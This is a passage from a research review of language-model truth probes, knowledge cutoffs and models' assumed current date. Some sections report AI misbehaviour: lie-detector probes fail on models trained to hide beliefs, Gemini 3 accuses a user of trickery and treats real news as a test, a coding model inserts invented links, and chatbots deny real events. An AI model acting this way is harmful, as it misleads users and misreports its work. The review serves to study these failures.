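where uᵢ is the i-th token. If a model gives each of ten tokens a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If a typing error makes one of them a one-in-10,000 token, the perplexity rises to about 20. Haller and colleagues treat a higher perplexity as a sign that a statement is less like the training data, which makes it a measure of how far out of distribution the input is.

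On the original True-False set, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B. On the altered versions, the AUC fell as perplexity rose. The table gives the slope of a line fitted to AUC against average perplexity, so a more negative number means a faster decline.

| Model | True-False, network | TruthfulQA, network | OpenBookQA, network | MMLU, network | True-False, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
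| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 0.29 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.44 | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.78 | −0.44 | −0.47 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.75 | −0.73 | −1.30 | −0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.77 | −1.76 | −0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −2.22 | −1.77 | −5.30 | −0.37 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −1.45 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.07 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.38 | −0.50 | −0.49 | −0.54 |
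| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.54 | −0.66 | −1.66 | −0.70 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.63 | −0.50 | −1.20 | −0.70 |

The linear probe gave broadly similar results, with a slope of −0.46 for Llama 3.1 8B on True-False. Haller and colleagues also repeated the MMLU test using only the questions this model answers correctly. The AUC was higher throughout but fell at least as fast, with a slope of −0.67 for the network, compared with −0.53 for all questions. A correct answer to the standard wording therefore doesn't guarantee a stable internal signal.

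Haller and colleagues conclude that models rely on superficial resemblance to their training data to judge whether a statement is true. If so, the internal states behind these judgements depend too much on phrasing to track the facts reliably, and a change in wording alone, which is a form of covariate shift, can make a model misjudge a statement it would otherwise judge correctly.

### Other explanations for the decline

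Some of the alterations may remove information needed to judge the sentence. For example, one wrong letter turns "Baghdad is in Iraq" into "Baghdad is in Iran", which the dataset would still label true. Even a model with robust knowledge could not judge such items correctly.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows how far a probe's score can fall when the best possible score falls. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated scientific studies, a task where he could calculate the best score any probe could get from the input. When the data changed, this best possible score (R²) fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the score of a probe for one quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The probe's drop alone looks like a damaged representation, but the probe recovered 78 per cent of the gap between a simple baseline and the best possible score before the change and 82 per cent after it.

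Haller and colleagues don't report such a ceiling, which could be measured by having people judge the same garbled sentences. The Yoda sentences are better evidence of brittleness than the typing errors, because reordering clauses leaves every word intact, yet the AUC still fell as perplexity rose.

Negation left perplexity and the scores of the retrained probes almost unchanged, although P(True) got worse. Haller and colleagues infer that the representation is robust to negation and that the earlier failures came from the trained probes. But a new probe could also succeed on negated sentences by treating close association as a sign of falsehood. Retraining therefore makes their test uninformative about negation, even though it makes the test informative about typing errors. It is more useful to test whether a probe trained on plain sentences also works on negated ones, as Poulis and colleagues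 did.

Perplexity is only a proxy for unfamiliarity, so Haller and colleagues checked it with OLMo, whose training data are public, by counting how often each six-token sequence in a statement occurs in those data. Across the versions of True-False, perplexity and the logarithm of the average count had a correlation of −0.69, and the AUC still fell as unfamiliarity rose when they measured unfamiliarity by the counts. However, translation into French lowered the AUC more than its small rise in perplexity would predict. The model may predict French text well but retrieve the facts less reliably in French, or the translation program may have introduced errors.

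Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but if both variables were standardised, a slope with one predictor would be a correlation and couldn't go below −1, yet one slope is −5.30. If the slopes are instead measured per unit of perplexity, they depend on how much perplexity changes. The typing error that raised the perplexity of a ten-token sentence from 10 to about 20 would raise that of a 200-token passage from 10 to only about 10.35, so the same loss of AUC would give the passage a slope about 28 times as steep. This may partly explain why the long history questions in MMLU have slopes near −2 while sociology, with short questions, has a slope of −0.57.

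For the same reason, it isn't clear that the largest Llama model is the most brittle or that Gemma 3 is the most robust. A flat slope can also mean that a probe's score was low to begin with and had little room to fall. Haller and colleagues left Llama 3.2 1B out of their size comparison because its AUC on the original sentences was only 0.59. With P(True), the 70-billion-parameter model declined more slowly on True-False than the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models.

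The new probes also used only the last token and a single layer, which Haller and colleagues chose because it worked best on the original sentences and kept for the altered ones. A model might need more layers to make sense of a garbled sentence, much as Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of arithmetic statements becomes readable in later layers than that of simple facts. The decline is therefore good evidence that the signal weakens at the layer where it was clearest, but weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

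### Signals that hold up better

Later work has found truth signals that carry over to a wide range of material. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But it did little better than chance (AUC about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, or when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against the user's expectations. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has both general and specialised truth directions, and that a probe trained on narrow material picks up a mixture of the two.

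Pushing activations along the specialised directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse. The general signal may therefore be one that a probe can read but the model hardly uses when it answers.

*Social Priors* (2026) reports a direction that survives further training. The study fitted it to Qwen3-32B, using city statements, their Spanish translations and the negations of both, and then applied it unchanged in 15 models. The AUC on 200 new statements was between 0.94 and 1.00. But at a threshold that accepted only 1 per cent of false statements, the direction identified just half of the true ones in the median model.

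Results on reworded text conflict, partly because the studies reword it differently. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.926 for reworded answers to unseen questions, but the rewording only added openings such as "To be precise" to the same answers. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) used synonyms, new sentence structures and translation into another language and back. In five models fine-tuned on wrong answers, a direction with an AUC above 0.999 on the original TruthfulQA questions scored between 0.52 and 0.59 on the reworded ones. The direction therefore depended on the wording, but the experimenters did not retrain the probe on the reworded questions, so it is unclear whether doing so would have recovered the signal.

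How well documented a fact is may also matter. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) distinguishes signals anchored in the question, which are more common for well-known people and things, from signals anchored in the answer, which are more common for obscure ones. A probe tested mainly on famous cities may therefore rely on a different signal from the one available for a little-known official.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the model to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. The activation probes did much worse on 13 models that Cooney had trained to hold hidden beliefs. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes. Many failed when models played characters such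 as a conspiracy theorist, especially at telling a character's correct answers from its incorrect ones.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains how such failures can occur without any loss of information. If a model always follows instructions in the probe's training data, the true answer and the prescribed answer are the same, so the probe can't learn which one to detect. Only examples where the two answers differ can show which one it detects.

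### Where likely text and the right answer differ

Popular misconceptions provide such examples for ordinary facts. In tests by Haller and colleagues, a network trained on TruthfulQA separated right from wrong answers well above chance, but this doesn't show that it detected truth. Correct answers to trick questions may contain more denials and qualifications than wrong ones, and the network could have learned that style instead. Training on plain facts and testing on misconceptions would be more convincing.

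*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses historical beliefs, such as that the sun goes round the earth, to distinguish what people believed from what is true. A probe that separated claims people in an era believed from claims they considered false had a direction almost perpendicular to the truth probe's. The truth signal is therefore not just a record of what people once believed. It could still reflect what present-day writers believe, because their beliefs agree with nearly all the labels. The paper also accepts that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood.

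The written record can also mislead about facts that everyone knows. People seldom write down what is obvious, which Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called reporting bias in 2013. Suppose writers come across 9,000 white sheep and 1,000 black ones, and mention the colour of one white sheep in a hundred but one black sheep in five. The record then contains 90 mentions of white sheep and 200 of black ones. A model that mirrored these counts would predict that most sheep are black. To get the right answer, it would have to infer from other text that writers mention black sheep because they are unusual.

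The probability of a sentence can affect a model's output even when the task involves no facts about the world. In 2023 Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode sentences written in a simple cipher. The rule is the same for every message, so its probability should not matter. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the sentences correctly when the answer was a high-probability sequence of words, and 13 per cent when it was a low-probability one. This shows that a model can favour likely text even when the prompt contains everything needed for the right answer. The test measures output on a task with a fixed procedure, so it provides little evidence about whether an internal truth signal exists.

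In 2024, the same group tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. It did much better than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did better when the right answer was probable text than when it was improbable.

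## Where a model's knowledge ends

A model's weights contain nothing about events after its training data ends, and often little about events shortly before. Most developers publish a single date for this limit, called the stated cutoff. The effective cutoff is the date when the model's knowledge of a subject actually ends. It can differ between subjects, so a model may be up to date on software and two years behind on tax law.

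### The dates developers publish

The newest models have stated cutoffs in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 30 April, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists June for the company's four latest models. The next table compares cutoffs like these with release dates. The release dates come mainly from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic (2026), Google DeepMind's *Model cards* and, for GPT-6 Astra, LLM Reference. The gap runs from the end of the cutoff month to the release date.

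| Model | Stated cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | September 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | October 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 4 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | 2 September 2026 | 5 months |
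| Gemini 3.8 Flash, some subjects | January 2025 | 2 September 2026 | 19 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 9½ months |

The gap is smallest at release and grows for as long as people use the model. Anthropic promises not to retire Claude Fable 5.1 before 1 September 2027, when its latest knowledge will be 14 months old. Developers can add a few later facts through the prompt. Willison (2026) quotes standing instructions in which Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 about June 2026 events that came after its training data.

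Gemini 3.8 Flash has two rows because Google says its cutoff varies by subject. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), users can expect information up to March 2026 in some domains, but in others the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, as in the rest of the Gemini 3 family. The document doesn't list the domains, so a user can't tell which date applies to a given question. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* gave a March 2026 cutoff without warning that knowledge might stop earlier in some domains.

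Anthropic distinguishes between two cutoff dates. The "training data" cutoff is when the data end, and the "reliable knowledge" cutoff is the date up to which users can depend on the model's knowledge. Both are June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives a knowledge cutoff of February 2025 but, in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a training data cutoff of July 2025. The model was therefore trained on some text from the five months in between, but Anthropic doesn't vouch for its knowledge of that period.

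### Matching a model to a month of Wikipedia

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimates a model's effective cutoffs without looking at its training data. It uses perplexity, which is lower for text that resembles what the model has read.

1. They took the 5,000 most-edited Wikipedia pages and collected each one as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They ran the first 512 tokens of every version through the model and computed the perplexity.
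3. For each month m, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5 per cent of the values and averaged the rest, which gave one number, p(m).
4. They rescaled these averages to run from 0 to 1:

   r(m) = (p(m) − p_min) / (p_max − p_min)

5. They took the month where r(m) is 0, the month the model fits best, as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Suppose one of the pages is about the office that passed from Alder to Birch in January 2025. Where the page names the office-holder, a model trained mostly on old copies gives "Alder" a higher probability than "Birch", so its perplexity is lower on versions from before the handover. The method adds up many such small differences.

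The method worked as expected on news. Cheng and colleagues also collected 500 *New York Times* articles for each month from January 2016 to July 2020. For models with training data up to 2020, perplexity rose on articles from early that year. On Wikipedia, the method often estimated a cutoff that was years too early. Wikipedia pages exist in many versions, whereas newspapers rarely rewrite old articles.

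| Model | Latest relevant training data | Month of best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-J, GPT-Neo | Wikipedia copy of March 2020 | March 2020 |
| LLaMA | Wikipedia copy of August 2022 | Between 2017 and 2020 |
| FalconRW | Web pages up to February 2023, without Wikipedia's own site | About January 2020 |
| RedPajama | Wikipedia copy of March 2023 | Mid-2019 |

Within the Pythia and LLaMA families, models of different sizes had their lowest perplexity at the same date. The method gave consistent results with as few as 100 pages. But the rescaling hides how much lower the perplexity is at the minimum, since r(m) runs from 0 to 1 whether the perplexity doubles or barely changes. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise readers to treat the result as a spread of dates when the minimum isn't sharp.

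### Why the best fit can be years early

To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of published training data for text resembling the Wikipedia pages. They matched each document to the monthly version of the page it most resembled. The models generally fitted best the versions from around the months with the most copies.

The dates are early partly because new web crawls contain old material. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly collects pages from across the web. A crawl from 2023 includes versions of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016, many of them on other websites. Copies on other sites gave FalconRW an effective cutoff for Wikipedia even though its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site.

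The other reason is that developers don't remove all duplicates. Their programs delete repeated text but miss copies with trivial differences. Two copies of the article on China's Qing dynasty survived in FalconRW's data because their footnote numbers differed. Even exact copies can survive. One version of the article on the actor Adam Sandler occurs ten times in RedPajama's crawl data. Old versions have had more time to accumulate copies, while the articles in an official copy of Wikipedia usually occur once.

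Removing duplicates can also make the effective cutoff earlier. The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, includes three copies of its March 2020 Wikipedia data by design. When Cheng and colleagues tested a version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data, the sharp minimum at March 2020 was gone and the best fit was earlier. This is their best evidence that the number of copies matters, because the two versions of Pythia differ mainly in which duplicates their training data contained.

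Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) concludes from these results that a model may often rely on dated documents when it answers questions. Ai2 develops OLMo, one of the models in the study. The conclusion is plausible, but Cheng and colleagues measured how well the models fit the wording of a page and didn't ask them any questions. RedPajama fits the Wikipedia of 2019 best but may still answer correctly when asked who won an election in 2021. The best fit could even fall in a month with few copies in the training data, because a 2019 version of a page shares much of its text with the versions from both 2017 and 2021.

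Researchers can't check the explanation on models with secret training data. The method also needs the probabilities a model assigns to a given text, which many commercial services don't provide. Van Adrichem and colleagues applied the method to five more models to compare its results with their own estimate from verb tense.

### Breaks in knowledge of the news

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) evaluated models' answers instead of their perplexity, so they could include commercial systems. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from them. They kept 1,713 questions, about seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the news came out. For example, they kept a question about the date of the actor Adan Canto's death (8 January 2024) but rejected one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in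 2021, which is the same every year.

The prompt told each model to write "I don't know" if it didn't know. Another language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matched the reference answer, and its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators.

Pęzik and colleagues put the scores in order of date and used an algorithm called PELT to find sudden drops. In its usual form for changes in an average, it divides the series into periods so as to minimise

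Σⱼ Σₜ (yₜ − ȳⱼ)² + βK

where yₜ is the score on question t, ȳⱼ is the average score in period j, the inner sum covers the questions in that period, K is the number of breaks, and β is a penalty for each break. Take the scores 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0. Without a break, the squared differences from the average add up to 6. A break in the middle reduces them to 1.5, and a second one would reduce them only to 1.25. With a penalty of 1, the algorithm therefore finds exactly one break.

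| Model | Stated cutoff | Date the model gives | Breaks in its scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 |
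| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

Pęzik and colleagues list a single stated cutoff date and at least one break for 22 models. In 16 of them, the last break came before the stated month. The median difference across all 22 was three months, and the difference for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ten months. A break also depends on how much a model retained from its training. The two Gemma models have the same stated cutoff, but the smaller one's last break came four months earlier, and its average score was only 0.36 even before that break.

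The cutoff dates that models give for themselves are even less reliable. gpt-oss-120b gives a date almost three years before the one its developer states. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its training made it overcautious or that it assesses its own knowledge badly. It may also be repeating September 2021 from its training text, since that was GPT-3.5 Turbo's cutoff and many documents probably name it as the cutoff of an OpenAI model. Text written before a model exists can't include that model's cutoff, so unless the developer adds the date in post-training, the model's answer is based mostly on what people wrote about earlier systems.

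### Several cutoffs in one model

Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. A single cutoff date would not show the difference between the first two periods. Pęzik and colleagues call such drops partial cutoffs and suggest that they correspond to phases of training. For example, Anthropic might have pretrained the model on data up to early 2023 and then added a smaller selection of later material.

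The first break looks less like missing knowledge after accounting for refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 28.7 per cent of the questions in the first period and 46.8 per cent in the second. If every refusal scored zero, its average on the questions it answered was about 1.75 in both periods. It may have declined more often because it knew less about recent events, or because it was too cautious about them.

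The date of the first break is another reason for doubt. It falls between 12 and 26 February 2023 in 12 of the 35 models, which come from nine developers. All nine are unlikely to have finished a phase of training in the same fortnight. The models may share a public source of data that thins out at that point, or the questions may become harder there. Grok 4 kept a high average until late 2024, so the later questions can be answered, but they could still be hard enough to lower the scores of models that know less.

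Breaks near the end of a model's data are easier to interpret. Grok 4's refusals rose from 6.5 to 77 per cent across its two breaks, which are close to its stated cutoff. Even there, a model may decline questions about months that its pretraining data covered. It may also answer correctly by chance about months the data did not cover, since a guess at the winner of a tennis match is right half the time.

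### Why the last months are thin

The final months before a model's cutoff are underrepresented in its training data, even when the developer includes everything available, because people keep writing about an event for years. The first reports appear within days, but biographies, coverage of court cases and anniversaries, and copies on other websites come later. Crawlers also need time to find new pages.

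Suppose each event leads to 100 documents in its first month and 10 in every month after that. The training data will then contain 100 documents about an event from the last month before the cutoff, 210 about one from a year before it and 690 about one from five years before it. The oldest event has nearly seven times as much coverage as the newest, although they were equally important.

RedPajama's training data tilt towards older text. They include the Wikipedia copy of March 2023, but Cheng and colleagues found that over 80 per cent of the Wikipedia documents in them were versions from before 2023. The model best fit Wikipedia versions from mid-2019, nearly four years older than the official copy. However, the 80 per cent figure comes from counting old and new versions of the same pages. Measuring thin coverage directly would require counting documents about comparable events of different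 ages.

Grok 4's scores on news questions don't show the long, gradual decline towards the cutoff that we should see if thin coverage affected all events equally. But Pęzik and colleagues chose stories reported by an average of ten outlets, so even the latest events had a fair amount of coverage from the first day. Thin coverage probably matters more for an appointment that only one local newspaper reported. It also doesn't explain the shared break of February 2023. A decline caused by thin coverage should move with the cutoff, but Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4 both have the break although their stated cutoffs are 13 months apart.

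## What year a model takes it to be

A model treats an event as past or future depending on the year it takes to be current. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured this assumed year from the verb tenses a model predicts and from its answers to direct questions. After post-training, the two measures usually agree closely, but they seem to depend on different mechanisms, and changing one rarely changes the other.

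### The year that verb tense implies

The first test gives a model the fragment "In [year] there" and records the probabilities of five possible next words. "Was" and "were" count as past tense. "Is", "are" and "will" count together as present or future, because English often uses the same verb forms for both. These five words took up more than 90 per cent of the probability, averaged over the years from 1950 to 2050, in every base model tested. The associative year is the first year y for which

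P(was or were | y) < P(is, are or will | y)

Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Year in the prompt | Was, were | Is, are, will |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 2022 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| 2023 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 2024 | 0.19 | 0.74 |

The past tense is ahead up to 2022 and behind from 2023, so this model's associative year is 2023.

Across 13 base models, the associative year was an average of 0.85 years away from the year the pretraining data ended. It was exactly right for four models, too early for eight and too late for one. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, and more than half of the remaining error came from one model whose estimate was five years too late. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years, but they designed it to date the best-fitting version of Wikipedia, not the end of the training data.

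The associative year follows the text record closely. OLMo 2 had two pretraining stages, which used different data. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted years and tenses in samples of the data from each stage and applied the same crossover rule to the counts.

| Source of the estimate | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 2022 | 2024 |
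| Counts of "In [year] there" followed by a verb | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts of a year and a tense in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

In the Alder and Birch example, old documents outnumbered new ones. Old text is less of a problem here because each year has its own counts, and documents from 2010 seldom mention 2023. When they do, they use the future tense, which moves the crossover earlier. This may be why most of the errors were toward earlier years.

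Van Adrichem and colleagues also looked for an internal state behind the 7-billion-parameter model's choice of tense. They paired prompts that mentioned different years and trained a search procedure to find a single direction in the residual stream that controls the tense. Copying the activation's value along such a direction from a prompt about 2200 into a run about 1960 should make the model predict a future tense. They found such a direction at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22. A random direction produced the expected tense in 14 per cent of cases, which is the share of pairs where both prompts called for the same tense anyway. The search failed completely in a network with random weights.

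The direction also worked with values copied from sums such as "100 + 200 + 1876 is". It succeeded over 90 per cent of the time in several early layers, but much less often in later ones. The early layers seem to respond to any number that looks like a year.

### The year a model states

The declarative year is the average answer to ten prompts such as "As of today, what is the year?", rounded to a whole number. Base models complete fragments instead, such as "Today, the year is".

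At the end of pretraining, the smaller OLMo 2 model had a declarative year of 2011, but its answers varied by prompt with a standard deviation of 15 years, and it gave its chosen year a probability of only about 6 per cent. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations, it answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60 per cent.

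To find out what caused the change, van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on altered data. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave a consistent answer, but it was 2021, with a probability of 19 per cent. When they added a constant to all the years in the examples, the declarative year moved by almost exactly that amount. Learning to follow instructions therefore makes the answer consistent, and the years in the examples largely determine which year the model gives.

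They found no consistent mechanism behind the declarative year. Switching off parts of the network affected the answer, but which parts mattered depended on the wording of the question. The first token was often the most important position, even when it had nothing to do with time. This negative result is weaker evidence than the positive result for tense, because they didn't search for a single direction for the declarative year, and switching off whole groups of layers could miss a shared direction.

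### Attempts to change both years

A developer can tell a model today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues tested this with every year from 1900 to 2250, using a version of the smaller OLMo 2 model that had been fine-tuned with a date in its system prompt. The declarative year matched the year in the prompt in 94.6 per cent of the 351 cases, and the associative year matched it in 1.7 per cent. The associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year the prompt gave.

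They also tried changing the weights, by fine-tuning on shifted years and by making knowledge edits aimed at one of the two measures. Each cell below gives the declarative year first and the associative year second.

| Target | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit aimed at the declarative year | Edit aimed at the associative year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
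| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2017 | 2017 / 2020 | 2017 / 2022 | 2022 / 2017 |
| 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

The edits changed the measure they were aimed at and left the other near its old value. With fine-tuning, the associative year matched the target in only one of the eight models, but it came within one year of the 2041 target and within eight years of the 2058 target. For the four targets in the past, it stayed at 2020 or later. Fine-tuning can therefore move the associative year some way into the future, where pretraining provides few examples of tense, but it doesn't seem to override the many past-tense sentences about 2021 and earlier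 years.

Larger models gave more varied results. With the target year in the system prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's declarative year was right every time, and its associative year was exactly right for 53.3 per cent of targets. Qwen3.5-9B's declarative year was also always right, but its associative year was right for only 1.1 per cent of targets. Gemma 3 4B was right more often on the associative year (39.9 per cent) than on the declarative year (23.1 per cent). The figure of 1.7 per cent is not typical of all models, although no model came close to matching both years.

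### A belief about the date or a habit of language

Someone who wakes from a long coma and learns that it is 2026 changes how she talks about 2024, recalculates her age and asks who is president. Her belief about the date is a single state that affects all these things. It's hard to identify such a state in the small OLMo model, because no change that van Adrichem and colleagues made to one measure reliably carried over to the other.

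Their account of the tense mechanism suggests a reason. They compare it to factual recall, in which a model retrieves a capital when given a country. If a model retrieves a tense when given a year, it need not store the current year. "Now" would only be the point where the retrieved tense changes, and a date in the prompt would have no stored year to overwrite. But they assumed a direct link from year to tense in the experiment and didn't test the alternative, that the model compares the year in the sentence with a stored current year and the direction encodes the result.

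In other tests, too, models seem to choose tense out of habit. OLMo 2 models preferred the past tense after "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", although the games took place more than two years after their training data ended. Sentences that begin this way are usually about past events. When van Adrichem and colleagues asked for the latest host, winner or office-holder in 18 recurring series, the answers didn't point to any single year.

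On the other hand, people who write last year's date on a form in January still have a belief about the year. Predicting a tense also isn't the same as asserting what year it is, since "In 2024 there" could come from a document written in 2022, where "will" is the right continuation. The small model's results fit two separately learned habits better than one belief, but Qwen3.5-27B's score suggests that the habits are partly connected.

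Commercial systems have made mistakes that look like habit overriding the correct date. In January 2026 a reporter asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 2027 was next year. According to Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026), it answered no, gave the date as 15 January 2026, and then corrected itself. ChatGPT made and corrected the same mistake, while Gemini 3 answered correctly. The initial "no" may come from text written before 2026, in which 2027 was almost never next year, but this is a guess.

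### Real events taken for fiction

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025 and told it the year was 2025. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it had no internet connection at first. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025) reports that the model accused him of trickery until it could look up the date, then apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* (2025) quotes the model as claiming "a massive case of temporal shock".

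Access to search didn't always solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) reports that when Gemini 3 Pro was asked in February 2026 who led the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its displayed reasoning described the search results from 2026 as something that "screams alternate reality or satire". In another answer, it treated the real models GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculation. In a third, it took the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as a further sign of a test. The author found the final answers nearly always reasonable, but the model used a lot of computation on treating the present as a hypothetical. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), a newsletter post, had described the same behaviour, with displayed reasoning that called an article about recent events "a purely fictional scenario". Google shows users a summary of the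 reasoning, so the quotations may not match the model's exact wording.

The training data may explain this. If the data ends in January 2025, every document in it that describes 2026 in the past tense is fiction or a mistake. A model could therefore learn to treat such accounts as invented, a rule that holds throughout its training data but fails when 2026 arrives. A commenter on the February post suggested a different cause: training to resist prompt injection, in which hostile text is used to give a model false information about its situation. Both explanations could be true, but there is no direct evidence for either.

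A model can also deny an event because its training data don't mention it. On the day the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, Brian Barrett of *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. Marcus (2026) reports in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and that the search service Perplexity blamed misinformation, adding that Maduro was president "as of late 2025". Google's system and Claude didn't make this mistake.

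If the capture had happened well before the training data ended, thousands of documents would mention it, so their absence would be good evidence that it hadn't happened. But documents about a later event would be missing whether or not it happened. To tell these cases apart, a system needs the current date and a good estimate of its own training cutoff. Marcus blames language models' lack of "stable, revisable world models." This can't be the whole explanation, because two other products built on language models answered correctly that morning and ChatGPT did so a few hours later, though Marcus suspects that OpenAI had patched the problem by hand.

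People shared these anecdotes because they were striking, so they don't show how often such failures happen. But some of the failures caused practical problems. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that the model added invented links to a website and later wrote that it had done so because it took 2026 to be in the future. Google's ordinary chatbot gave the same user current, working links.

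### Asking a model to reason from an earlier date

Researchers sometimes test a model's forecasting without waiting for the future by asking about events that have already happened and telling the model to use only knowledge from before a certain date. In people, knowing an outcome makes it seem more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff described this effect, now called hindsight bias, in 1975.

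Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested such instructions on nine models with 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They sorted the questions into those whose outcomes came before every model's stated cutoff and those whose outcomes came after all the cutoffs. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was earlier than any of the outcomes. For each forecast they calculated the Brier score,

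B = (p − y)²

where p is the probability the model gives and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.25. If the instruction worked, the models should do about equally well on both groups of questions.

The instruction removed only 48 per cent of the models' advantage on the earlier questions. The share ranged from 33 per cent for politics and geopolitics to 91 per cent for business. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of widely reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress.

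Step-by-step reasoning made little further difference. The remaining gap was larger for three models trained to reason at length (0.086) than for the other six (0.064). This doesn't show that training to reason weakens compliance, because the reasoning models may have remembered more outcomes. When they had to show their steps, 98.8 per cent of their written reasoning made no reference to later events, yet the gap remained. The absence of such references is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't know about those events.

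Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the earlier group of questions and 0.243 on the later one, which suggests the later questions were not much harder. In the same comparison, the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. The models' scores probably come from runs without the instruction, since the gaps reported with it are only about half as large.

Comparing two models on the same questions gives more convincing evidence. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose answers neither model could know, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

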